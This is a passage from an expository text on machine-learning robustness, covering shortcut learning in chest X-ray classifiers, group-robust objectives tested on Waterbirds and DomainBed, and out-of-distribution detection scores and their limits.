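*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a related problem. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many classifiers that do equally well on held-out images from D. Some of these classifiers may rely on the right features and others on shortcuts. A procedure that chooses only by performance on D chooses among them arbitrarily.

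With the stars and moons, a rule based on shape would have scored just as well as the shortcut, but some shortcuts do improve the score. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink surgeons had used to mark suspicious spots. The surgeons may have known things that the photograph doesn't show. If so, the ink adds information, and the classifier with the lowest population risk has to use it. The pneumonia rates at NIH and Mount Sinai create the same conflict between minimizing risk and avoiding the shortcut.

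To detect underspecification, D'Amour's team trained the same model repeatedly, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed that sets the starting weights. They then ran stress tests, which check behaviour that testing on ordinary held-out images doesn't. Networks with equal held-out scores performed differently on the stress tests, in general computer vision, medical imaging and the team's applications outside imaging. If the data had forced every network to use the same shortcut, they should all have failed in the same way.

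The COVID-19 detectors also fit this pattern. Over repeated runs, the AUC of networks trained on the first dataset had a standard deviation of 0.006 on held-out images and 0.04 on the Spanish ones. The comparison is rough because each run also used a different split of the data and scores close to 1 have little room to vary. Still, an engineer who trained one network and checked it only on held-out images could not have known whether it was one of the better ones on the Spanish images. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that DeGrave's team audited hundreds of models to allow for this randomness.

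### Is a shortcut useful at one hospital?

If a network will only ever be used at hospitals A and B, there seems to be no good reason to stop it from using their pneumonia rates. Doctors take into account how common a disease is among their patients, and the calculation above gave the correct probabilities for those hospitals. DeGrave told the Allen School that a shortcut such as inferring a higher risk from a patient's age "is not wrong per se". The problem, he said, is that doctors expect the answer to reflect signs of disease in the image and can't see that it reflects something else.

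I think the objection's arithmetic is correct, but the objection holds only if the rates stay fixed and the doctor knows that the network has already used them. For the patient at hospital B whose correct probability was 17%, a doctor who believes the network's answer is based only on the lungs, and adjusts it for B's rate of 2%, counts that rate twice and gets 0.4%. It would be safer to have the network assess only the lungs and the hospital explicitly adjust the result for its current rate.

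Some shortcuts predict well but have no clinical use. Zech and colleagues point out that many X-rays of a collapsed lung show the chest tube used to treat it. A network that detects the tube could score well at every hospital but miss undiagnosed patients in the emergency department, who don't have a tube yet.

### Later tests at other hospitals

More recent results are mixed. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes classifiers that each test a dataset for one kind of shortcut. They could separate positive from negative X-rays by sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an open COVID-19 dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This suggests that careful data collection can help, though other shortcuts could remain in those three datasets. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest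 Radiographs* (2025) warns that shortcut learning isn't specific to COVID-19 or to certain architectures, and that adding data doesn't necessarily help.

A 2025 review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, compares internal and external results in six studies published since 2022. Four of them give directly comparable figures:

| Task | Measure | Internal | External |
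| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COVID-19, influenza or neither, chest CT | AUC | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Prostate cancer, MRI | AUC | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Multiple sclerosis lesions, brain MRI | AUC | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Bone metastases, whole-body CT | Balanced accuracy | 86.8% | 83.4% |

These drops are far smaller than those of the COVID-19 detectors of 2020. In the multiple sclerosis study, the drop was small largely because the model was also trained on computer-generated images. Without them, the external AUC was 0.836. So large losses at new hospitals aren't inevitable, but six studies are a small sample, and developers whose systems fail elsewhere have less reason to publish.

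A classifier whose performance drops only slightly at a new hospital can still be relying on a shortcut that works at both hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex from X-rays at new hospitals almost as well as at the original one. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, a detector could use sex to improve its score on the external test without detecting any signs of disease.

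D'Amour and colleagues noted in 2020 that some reporting standards for medical AI already required tests on data from a different distribution. They also described two kinds of test that can catch problems an external score misses. One breaks the results down by group. The joint pneumonia network, for example, scored 0.931 overall but only 0.805 and 0.733 within the two hospitals. The other changes one detail of an image and checks whether the answer changes, as DeGrave's team did with the markers. Both tests require someone to suspect the right group or detail beforehand. At Mount Sinai, the researchers learned about the reversed images only after a network had separated the departments perfectly.

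## Waterbirds and objectives meant to replace average loss

At hospitals A and B, a network could lower its average loss by using the hospital marker. Many researchers have tried to replace the average with an objective that doesn't favour such shortcuts. They often test these objectives on Waterbirds, a dataset with a known shortcut, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*.

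### Four groups of birds

The team cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water (an ocean or a lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). A classifier has to decide whether the bird is a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background:

| Group | Training images | Share | Accuracy of a rule that uses only the background |
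| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% |

The background rule classifies 4,555 of the 4,795 images correctly (95.0%). Its worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any of the four groups, is 0%.

Sagawa and colleagues used ERM to fine-tune a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet until it labelled every Waterbirds training image correctly. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The worst group had little effect on the average because the team weighted the test groups by their shares of the training set.

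Let L_g be the average loss on group g, which has n_g of the n training images. ERM minimises Σ_g (n_g/n) L_g, so the waterbirds on land have a weight of only 1.2%. The alternative objectives change this formula, and each needs information that ERM doesn't use. An environment, or domain, is a place where images are collected, such as a hospital, or a way of collecting them.

| Objective | Quantity to minimise | Extra information |
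| --- | --- | --- |
| Reweighting | Σ_g L_g / m, for m groups | The group of every training image |
| Group DRO | max_g L_g | The group of every training image |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Σₑ Lₑ, on condition that one final layer is the best possible in every environment e | The environment of every training image, and at least two environments |
| Domain-invariant features | Σₑ Lₑ + λ × distance between the features of different environments | The environments, or unlabelled images from the place of use |

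### Reweighting and group DRO

Reweighting gives each group the same total weight, so one waterbird on land counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. The background rule then has an error of 50%.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the average loss on the group where it is highest. No mixture of the groups can have a higher average loss, so if this loss is low, the overall average stays low however the groups' proportions change. During training, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and uses the weights in the next gradient step.

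Fixed group weights can't always produce the same result as group DRO. Suppose training can reach three classifiers: A, with losses of 0 and 1 on two groups, B, with losses of 1 and 0, and C, with a loss of 0.6 on both. Group DRO picks C because its worst-group loss is the lowest. For any weights that add up to 1, C has a weighted loss of 0.6, while either A or B has one of at most 0.5, so reweighting never picks C. Sagawa and colleagues give a similar counterexample and prove that suitable weights do exist when the loss is convex, which it isn't for neural networks.

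Both methods have trouble when the network can fit every training image. If the loss is zero on each image, it is also zero on average, on the worst group and under any weights, so the network's weakness on rare groups appears only on new images. CelebA is a dataset of celebrity faces in which the task is to recognise blond hair, and very few of the blond people are men. On this dataset, group DRO with standard settings had exactly the same worst-group accuracy as ERM.

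The team's solution was to prevent a perfect fit, either with weight decay up to 10,000 times stronger than usual or by stopping after one pass through the data. These are the worst-group test accuracies in per cent:

| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Strong weight decay | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
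| One pass | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

Strong regularisation lowers ERM's worst-group accuracy, because a network that can't fit every image reduces its average loss most by fitting the large groups. With strong weight decay, ERM's worst-group accuracy on the Waterbirds training images was 35.7%, against 97.5% for group DRO. With standard settings, group DRO raised worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds by 17 points, although Sagawa and colleagues write that it brings no improvement with those settings.

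Small groups also tend to have larger generalisation gaps. To allow for this, the team added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where C is a constant, so that training reduces the loss further on small groups. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. After a wider search over settings, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% for ERM, 88.0% for reweighting and 91.4% for group DRO. Most of the gain over ERM therefore came from knowing the groups, and only 3.4 points came from using group DRO instead of reweighting.

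The search itself used group labels, because the team chose the settings with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set. In that set, each type of bird appeared equally often on land and water backgrounds. If the set had matched the training set's proportions, it would have contained about 14 waterbirds on land, and one mistake would have changed the accuracy for that group by 7 points.

The groups don't have to be exactly right. On CelebA, the researchers replaced the person's sex with whether they wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Group DRO still had a worst-group accuracy of 78.9% on the original four groups. But the training set must contain the rare groups. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports that group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 82.2%, but 27.6% when the mismatched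 groups are removed from training, which leaves only groups where the background rule is right.

Sometimes the groups are the classes, so the labels already identify them. Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2020) note in *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation* that a ResNet-50 with an average error of about 24% on ImageNet has an error of about 80% on some classes. An engineer who knows how common each class will be where the classifier will be used can weight the losses accordingly, and one who has unlabelled images from there can estimate the proportions. For engineers who have neither, Zhang and colleagues minimise the worst loss over all class proportions within a chosen distance of those in the training set.

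### Invariant predictors

Arjovsky, Bottou, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz proposed a different approach in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). They split the network into a part Φ that computes features and a final layer w that turns features into answers. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) states their condition as

w ∈ arg min Rₑ(v ∘ Φ) over all final layers v, for every training environment e

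where Rₑ is the expected loss in environment e. The same final layer must be the best one everywhere.

Suppose two parks supply equal numbers of images, and each park's images are split equally between waterbirds and landbirds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the images from the first park and 80% of those from the second, while the bird's shape gives the right answer 85% of the time in both. Over the pooled images, the background is right 87.5% of the time, so a network that could use only one of the two would have a lower training error with the background. But a final layer that uses only the background should give "waterbird" a probability of 0.95 over water in the first park and 0.80 in the second. No single layer of this kind is best in both parks, so the condition excludes the background. It allows the shape, which is equally reliable in both. If the background matched the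 bird 95% of the time in both parks, the condition would allow the background too. Waterbirds has only one training environment, so someone must divide its images into several before the method can be used.

*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) calls the exact problem generally infeasible because it contains a second minimisation for every environment. Arjovsky's team replaced the condition with a penalty on the slope of each environment's loss with respect to the final layer, because that slope is zero at the best final layer. Their main guarantee applies only when the features and final layer are linear and the environments are sufficiently diverse. A network with zero loss on every training image also has zero penalty, so this objective still has the problem of perfect fit.

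### Matching the features

Other methods try to give the features the same distribution in every environment. CORAL penalises differences in the features' means and covariances. DANN trains a second network to guess the environment from the features, and trains the first network to make the guesses fail. The theory behind this is a bound that Ben-David and co-workers published in 2010. In a simple form, for every classifier h in a model class,

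R(h, D′) ≤ R(h, D) + d(D, D′) + J

Here d is the largest difference between how often two classifiers in the class disagree on D and how often the same two disagree on D′. J is the smallest total risk, R(h*, D) + R(h*, D′), of any single classifier h* in the class.

Under D′, h is wrong only on images where h* is wrong or h and h* disagree. The probability that they disagree is at most d higher under D′ than under D, and under D they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding up these probabilities proves the bound.

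An engineer can estimate d from unlabelled images, but J depends on the labels in D′, and matching the features can raise J. Pneumonia appeared in 40% of the X-rays at hospital A and 2% at hospital B. If the features have the same distribution at both hospitals, the classifier answers "pneumonia" for the same share p of patients at each. Its error is at least the difference between p and 40% at A, and between p and 2% at B. These differences add up to at least 38 points, so the average of the two error rates is at least 19%, hardly better than the 21% from always answering "no pneumonia". A variant of DANN avoids this by matching the features within each class, which requires labels in every environment.

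The bound also requires images from D′. In domain generalisation, engineers have none, so they match the training environments with each other and assume that the new environment will resemble them.

### DomainBed and the choice of a model

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four people who had proposed invariant risk minimisation, then tested it alongside other methods. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced DomainBed, which compares ERM with eight alternatives on seven datasets. One dataset, PACS, has seven classes in four environments: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. They hid one environment at a time and trained on the others. They tried 20 random settings for each algorithm and hidden environment and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. No alternative clearly beat carefully tuned ERM.

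ERM also exceeded the best earlier results on four datasets, with 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS and 67.5% against 65.5% on Office-Home. That comparison favours ERM, because most earlier work on PACS used the smaller ResNet-18, while DomainBed used ResNet-50. The comparison among the nine algorithms is fairer, since they all used the same networks and the same number of trials.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose among the 20 settings in three ways:

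- By accuracy on held-out images from the training environments. This assumes that the test images resemble the training images.
- By holding out each training environment in turn and averaging the accuracies on them. This assumes that the environments are themselves draws from a common distribution.
- By accuracy on labelled images from the hidden environment, with one query per setting. They call this an oracle and don't accept it as a valid benchmark.

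The selection method can matter more than the objective. In the earlier example, the classifiers differ in how often they go by the background rather than the object. Selecting on held-out images from D yields the one that always goes by the background, which scores 50% on D′. The oracle, choosing from the same set, picks the one that always goes by the object, which scores 80%.

Published methods can be just as sensitive to how their settings are chosen. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a network with ERM, then trains a second one with extra copies of the images that the first misclassified. *SAGE* (2026) lists JTT's worst-group accuracy on CelebA as 81.1% with group labels on the validation images and 40.6% without them. An objective that uses no group labels can therefore succeed because engineers used such labels to choose its settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that an algorithm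 without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

### WILDS and later tests

Some of DomainBed's shifts are artificial, such as rotated digits. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects datasets with shifts that arise in practice, including the tissue images from different hospitals, the wildlife camera images and the satellite images that Miller and colleagues studied. Most of these datasets have a validation set from places that appear in neither the training nor the test set. In Camelyon17, for example, the training images come from three hospitals, the validation images from a fourth and the test images from a fifth.

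Choosing a network by its accuracy on images from a second unfamiliar hospital falls between DomainBed's first method and its oracle. Networks that did equally well at Camelyon17's training hospitals differed widely at the new one, so accuracy at the training hospitals can't be used to pick the good ones. Accuracy at another hospital can be, if the two unfamiliar hospitals differ from the training hospitals in similar ways. Even so, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) summarizes the result as substantial gaps on natural shifts, even for methods that excel on synthetic ones.

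*Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021) found that DomainBed's published code and random seeds generated different settings from those behind its published results. DomainBed's main finding has held up better. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) cites later work by Teterwak and co-workers, in which better starting weights and modern training made ERM even stronger.

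Recent results suggest that new objectives may still improve on ERM. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports average accuracies on PACS of 83.8% for ERM, 83.5% for CORAL, 81.1% for invariant risk minimisation and 86.4% for a newer method, SAGM. On TerraIncognita, where the test photographs come from wildlife cameras at new locations, ERM scores only 47.2%.

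A gain can also depend on how much of the network is trained. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) proposes an objective that gained between 2.1 and 4.2 points on three DomainBed datasets with the feature layers frozen. When the whole network was trained and tested on PACS photographs, the new objective scored 95.0%, ERM 95.1% and invariant risk minimisation 95.2%. Photographs are the easiest of the four environments, so this result doesn't rule out a gain on sketches, where ERM with frozen feature layers scored 37.6%.

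### Retraining only the last layer

In 2022 Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson found that a network trained with ERM often has the features it needs but fails because of how its last layer combines them. To fix this, they train with ERM, freeze every layer except the last, and retrain that layer on a small set of images with balanced groups.

For example, let b be +1 for a waterbird's shape and −1 for a landbird's, and let g be +1 for water and −1 for land. Suppose that ERM's last layer computes b + 3g and predicts "waterbird" when the result is positive. A waterbird on land gets 1 − 3 = −2, so it is misclassified. In a balanced set, g carries no information about the bird, so retraining the last layer moves g's weight towards zero, and the same features then give the right answer. Retraining the last layer could not help if ERM had never learned b.

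*SAGE* lists these accuracies on Waterbirds, in per cent:

| Use of group labels | Method | Worst group | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training and validation | Group DRO | 89.9 | 92.0 |
| Retraining the last layer on validation images | Last-layer retraining | 92.9 | 93.3 |
| Choosing settings on validation images | JTT | 86.7 | 93.3 |
| Choosing settings on validation images | LfF, which concentrates on images that a deliberately biased network gets wrong | 78.0 | 91.2 |
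| None | DISC, which uses a prepared bank of visual concepts | 88.7 | 93.8 |

Last-layer retraining does best, but the balanced validation set has more than twice as many images of waterbirds on land as the training set, which has 56. Part of its lead over group DRO may come from those extra images. DISC does well without group labels, though it gets information about backgrounds from its bank of concepts instead.

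These scores leave little room for improvement on Waterbirds, since the worst group is now within half a point of the average. Scores for the same method also vary between papers. For group DRO, *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports 91.6%, while the background-swapping study reported 82.2%. This 9-point difference is larger than most of the differences in the table, so a lead of a few points over a published figure is weak evidence that a new method is better.

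Balanced proportions aren't enough by themselves. *Mind the Tail* (2026) studies how to choose a small training set from Waterbirds. Random selection gave a worst-group accuracy of 52.3%, which rose to 63.7% when the selection included a larger share of mismatched images. With the same group quotas, choosing the easiest images gave 64.0%, but choosing the most difficult ones gave 52.2%, which cancelled the benefit of the better proportions.

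### Classifying with a generative model

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, change the question that the network answers. An ordinary classifier learns p(y | x), the probability of a label given the image. A generative classifier learns p(x | y), the probability of the image given a label, and chooses

the class y with the highest p(x | y) p(y)

The team used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. To classify an image, they added random noise to it and had the model predict the noise once for each class. They repeated this with 100 noise samples and chose the class with the lowest average prediction error.

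A generative model has to model the whole image, so it can't stop learning once the background predicts the label, as networks trained with cross-entropy tend to do. In principle, it then relies most on the features that most consistently match the label.

Li and colleagues compared this approach with ERM, JTT, LfF and last-layer retraining. They chose all settings by accuracy on ordinary validation images, without group labels. The table gives accuracies in per cent, with the best ordinary alternative to ERM in the middle column:

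| Dataset and shifted measure | ERM, usual | ERM, shifted | Best alternative, shifted | Generative, usual | Generative, shifted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 88.8 | 32.2 | 32.9 | 96.8 | 79.4 |
| CelebA, worst group | 92.4 | 50.5 | 68.9 | 91.2 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 95.2 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 98.3 | 90.8 |
| Satellite images, later years, worst region | 51.1 | 27.5 | 31.8 | 62.8 | 35.8 |
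| Online comments (text), worst group | 90.6 | 53.3 | 58.1 | 79.8 | 61.4 |

The generative classifiers had the best score under shift on all five datasets, though they led by only half a point on CelebA. On Waterbirds and the satellite images, they lay on the same line as ordinary networks, so their gain under shift was about what their higher usual accuracy predicts. They showed effective robustness on CelebA and the comments, where their usual accuracy was lower than ERM's, and possibly on Camelyon17.

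ERM's worst-group accuracy of 32.2% on Waterbirds is far below the 60.0% that Sagawa's team found, mainly because Li's team trained the classifiers from scratch instead of starting from ImageNet pre-training. The generative classifier still used some pre-training, because a pre-trained encoder compressed its input images. With a simple encoder fitted only to Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy fell from 79.4% to 61.7%, which is still nearly twice ERM's. On Camelyon17, the simple encoder did better than the pre-trained one.

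The method is also slow. It runs the model 200 times per image for two classes, and at the same rate it would need 100,000 runs for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Li and colleagues call this impractically slow. They also found that generative classifiers don't always do better. In a simplified problem with a reliable main feature and a shortcut that was right 90% of the time, a linear generative classifier almost ignored the shortcut after 16 examples. When they made the main feature four times as noisy, the generative classifier did worse than an ordinary linear classifier, both with and without the shift.

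### Groups that the training set lacks

Every group-based method needs examples of its groups. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu, 2026) tested networks on groups absent from training. A ResNet-50 learned 25 broad categories, such as "dog", from 383 narrower ImageNet classes. Its accuracy was 91.0% on new images of those classes and 60.7% on 3,872 other classes from the same 25 categories. Its average confidence fell less, from 93.4% to 82.3%.

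The unseen classes lowered confidence by 10.8 points, while blur and other corruptions that reduced accuracy by the same amount lowered it by 18.6 points. Confidence is therefore a less reliable warning of errors when the image is clear but the kind of dog is new. On iNaturalist, the network learned from about 137 species per category instead of 15 classes, and accuracy fell by only 12.6 points. This suggests that broader coverage helps, although the datasets also differ in other ways.

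In the extreme case for Waterbirds, the training set has no mismatched images. The background and the bird then predict the label equally well, so neither group DRO nor last-layer retraining on such images steers the model toward using the bird. Yet *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports a worst-group accuracy of 83.0% in this case, and *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports more than 90%. Both methods rely on knowledge that people supplied and the training images lacked. The 2025 method uses the fact that both classes belong to a broader class, birds. The 2026 method makes the image features of models such as CLIP insensitive to backgrounds before the models learn the two classes.

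How much a new objective can help therefore depends on what engineers know about the shift. If they know the shortcut and have even a hundred or so images that contradict it, retraining the last layer takes little compute and works about as well as any other method. If they know only that the images come from several hospitals, the DomainBed results give them little reason to expect a special objective to beat well-tuned ERM, and a validation set from another hospital may help more than either.

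## Images that belong to none of the classes

Every method tried on Waterbirds must still label each photograph "waterbird" or "landbird", even if it shows a teapot. Test sets mostly leave out images like this, though Volkov and colleagues found that 3.8% of ImageNet's validation images show none of the 1,000 classes. In everyday use there may be nobody to remove such images, and the classifier labels them, often with high confidence.

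### Probabilities that must add up to 1

A network computes a score fₖ(x) for each class k, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p(k; x) = exp(fₖ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

Suppose that a network has three classes, cat, dog and frog, and computes these scores:

| Image | Scores (cat, dog, frog) | Probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cat | 11, 8, 7 | 93.6%, 4.7%, 1.7% |
| A teapot | 4, 1, 0 | 93.6%, 4.7%, 1.7% |
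| Another teapot | 1, 1, 1 | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% |

Softmax depends only on the differences between the scores, so the model labels the first teapot "cat" with the same confidence (highest probability) as the real cat. The second teapot gets the lowest confidence possible with three classes, but it still gets a label. The probabilities are calculated as if every image showed a cat, a dog or a frog.

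Ordinary training doesn't correct this, because images that D never produces have no effect on the loss.

### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for extreme cases with a program that stored, for each class, the image to which the network had so far given the highest probability of that class. At each step, the program altered a randomly chosen stored image and ran the network on the result. If the new image had a higher probability for any class than that class's stored image, it replaced the stored image.

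The first version of the program altered pixels independently. Within 50 generations it produced, for each of the ten digits, static that a network trained on MNIST classified as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. It did worse against AlexNet, whose median confidence was 21.59% after 20,000 generations, though the program reached 99% for 45 classes. A second version evolved formulas that compute a pixel's colour from its position, which produced regular patterns. AlexNet's median confidence for these was 88.11% after 5,000 generations. People couldn't recognise most of these patterns, but many contained some feature of the class, such as red stitching on white for "baseball".

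Nguyen and colleagues' main explanation is that a classifier only divides up the space of images. The region it assigns to "baseball" can be far larger than the part that photographs of baseballs occupy, and an image deep inside that region can look nothing like a baseball.

They also retrained the networks with the fooling images as an extra class. On MNIST, 15 rounds of this didn't help, because the program always found new images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, the network's median confidence in fooling images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network had partly learned to recognise the generator's style. It also put 45 of 70 pictures from a similar generator into the extra class, although people had bred these pictures to look like real objects.

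These experiments prove that fooling images exist, but a camera is unlikely to produce one by accident.

### Confidence far from the training images

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a very common kind of network becomes arbitrarily confident on some inputs. ReLU networks, which include the ResNets, are built from units that return max(0, t). Such a unit is linear on either side of zero, so the whole network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions. Within each region, every score has the form

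fₖ(x) = vₖ·x + aₖ

Now multiply all the values of an image x by a growing factor α. The inputs αx move outwards along a straight line. Because the regions are convex, the line can't return to one it has left, and because their number is finite, it ends up in one region for good. There, the difference between the scores of classes k and j is

α(vₖ − vⱼ)·x + aₖ − aⱼ

For the class with the largest vₖ·x, this difference grows without limit for every other j, so that class's probability approaches 1. The proof requires that no two classes have the same v in a region, which is nearly always true of trained networks. If the constants aₖ are zero, doubling the first teapot's pixel values raises the confidence from 93.6% to 99.7%, and tripling them raises it to 99.99%.

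Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues therefore tested the idea on noise. For a CIFAR-10 network, the median factor by which they had to multiply a noise image to reach 99.9% confidence was 8.1. When they clipped the values back to the permitted range, 99.9% of the images still had a confidence above 95%. Dividing the scores by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, doesn't remove the effect, because the differences between scores still grow without limit as the input is scaled up.

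### Scores for detecting outside images

A detector gives each image a score and rejects the image if the score is below a threshold. These are three common scores, with signs chosen so that higher means more likely to belong:

| Method | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Highest softmax probability | maxₖ p(k; x) |
| Energy score | ln Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)) |
| Mahalanobis distance | −min over classes c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c) |

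Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the probability as a simple baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). They warned that the probability alone is a misleading measure of confidence, even where it ranks images usefully. The probability can't separate the cat from the first teapot, but the energy score can (11.07 for the cat and 4.07 for the teapot), because it also depends on how large the class scores are.

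The third method measures how far the features e(x), taken from the layer before the scores, are from the nearest class average μ_c. The covariance matrix Σ gives more weight to distance in directions where the training features vary little.

A fourth approach, outlier exposure, changes the training. It adds images that belong to none of the classes and a second loss term, which is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability for those images.

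Researchers usually report two measures. AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the pneumonia studies, is here the probability that a random image from the known classes scores higher than a random outside image. The false-positive rate at 95% is the share of outside images that pass the threshold when it is set so that 95% of images from the known classes pass.

Hein and colleagues used both to test a form of outlier exposure that needs only noise. For each noise image, they trained on a nearby image where the network's confidence was highest. The scores below are highest softmax probabilities for networks trained on CIFAR-10:

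| Outside images | AUROC, ordinary | False positives, ordinary | AUROC, noise training | False positives, noise training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House numbers | 0.850 | 78.3% | 0.981 | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-100, photographs of other objects | 0.856 | 71.5% | 0.852 | 71.1% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 0.035 | 100% | 0.999 | 0.8% |

The ordinary detector let through nearly four in five house numbers, despite an AUROC of 0.850. Noise training eliminated most of these misses without raising the test error, but it did not improve detection of the CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much more like the training images.

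### Are detectors answering the right question?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that no better score will solve the problem. The highest softmax probability measures how uncertain the network is about which label to choose, and feature distance measures how unusual the features are. Neither measures whether the image comes from a different distribution. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs may assign a high probability to "cat" for an image of an airplane, because training required only the features that separate the two animals.

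They tested this with a network trained to classify CIFAR-10's airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. The task didn't require features that separate cats from dogs, and the network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. When Mahalanobis distance was used to detect dogs as outside images, its AUROC was 0.537, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

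Uncertainty is an unreliable sign that an image belongs to none of the classes. ImageNet photographs with several valid labels also get low confidence, and the AUROC for separating them from outside images was only about 0.6. Outside images can also get high confidence. Across 14 ImageNet models, over 60% of outside images on average passed the 95% threshold for scores such as highest probability and energy.

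To test how well a model's features could separate known images from outside ones, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features of both, although a real detector never gets outside images to train on. Even with a very large DINOv2 model, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect. They call this shortfall irreducible for any detector that uses the features, which is too strong, since a curved boundary might separate images that a linear one can't. Independently of that claim, they found that keeping only the most useful feature directions raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by over 10 points on average, but these directions differed between outside datasets, so nobody can choose them in advance.

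They object to the usual remedies for similar reasons. Outlier exposure improved detection on most test sets but cut accuracy on shifted images of the known classes by over 10%. A model trained with an extra "other" class of cups and skyscrapers put bottles and cans in that class but not hamsters and mice, which were closer to porcupines, one of the known classes.

Whether an image x is an outsider depends on the ratio of its probability p(x) among known images to its probability among outside images. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that a generative model could recognise fooling images by their low p(x), but this leaves out the second probability. Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which the known data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and the outside data follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A perfect model of the known data assigns −2 and 2 the same probability,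 and its AUROC is 0.855. A model with a mean far below zero fits the known data very badly, but its AUROC rises to 0.921 because it assigns higher probability to smaller values.

The criticism convincingly shows that these scores offer no guarantees, but it is less convincing as an argument that they aren't useful. A score that measures something else can still correlate with whether an image belongs to none of the classes, and many AUROCs are well above 0.5. Li and colleagues themselves accept that pre-training on many classes generally helps.

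### Detection and ordinary accuracy

Several earlier studies found that more accurate classifiers are also better at detecting images that belong to none of their classes. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested this on 56 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet in different ways. They tried each with 21 detectors on eight datasets of such images.

Average AUROC rose with accuracy up to 76.19%, the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50, and then fell slightly. The rank correlation between the two was 0.38 below that point and −0.08 above it. The fall is so weak that it may be safer to say AUROC stopped improving than to say it declined. The rise may not be due to accuracy alone, because most of the less accurate networks were adversarially trained, which may affect detection in other ways.

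Krumpl and colleagues attribute the fall to training methods that raise accuracy by blending images or softening labels. These methods compress the features and narrow the range of the highest scores, so the scores of known and outside images overlap more. The effect depends on the detector, and the pairing of detector and network explained 21% of the variation in AUROC. A detector that does best on the standard ResNet-50 may therefore do poorly on a newer network. The main study covers only one architecture.

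They also asked whether detectors only pick out images that the network gets wrong. The table gives average AUROCs in per cent. The second detector uses the distance to the nearest training images in feature space, and GRAM compares an image's statistics from many layers with those of the training images.

| Detector | Correctly classified images vs outside | Misclassified images vs outside | Correct vs misclassified |
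| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest softmax probability | 90.72 | 67.70 | 84.75 |
| Nearest neighbours | 89.13 | 83.96 | 63.15 |
| GRAM | 89.67 | 89.66 | 50.03 |

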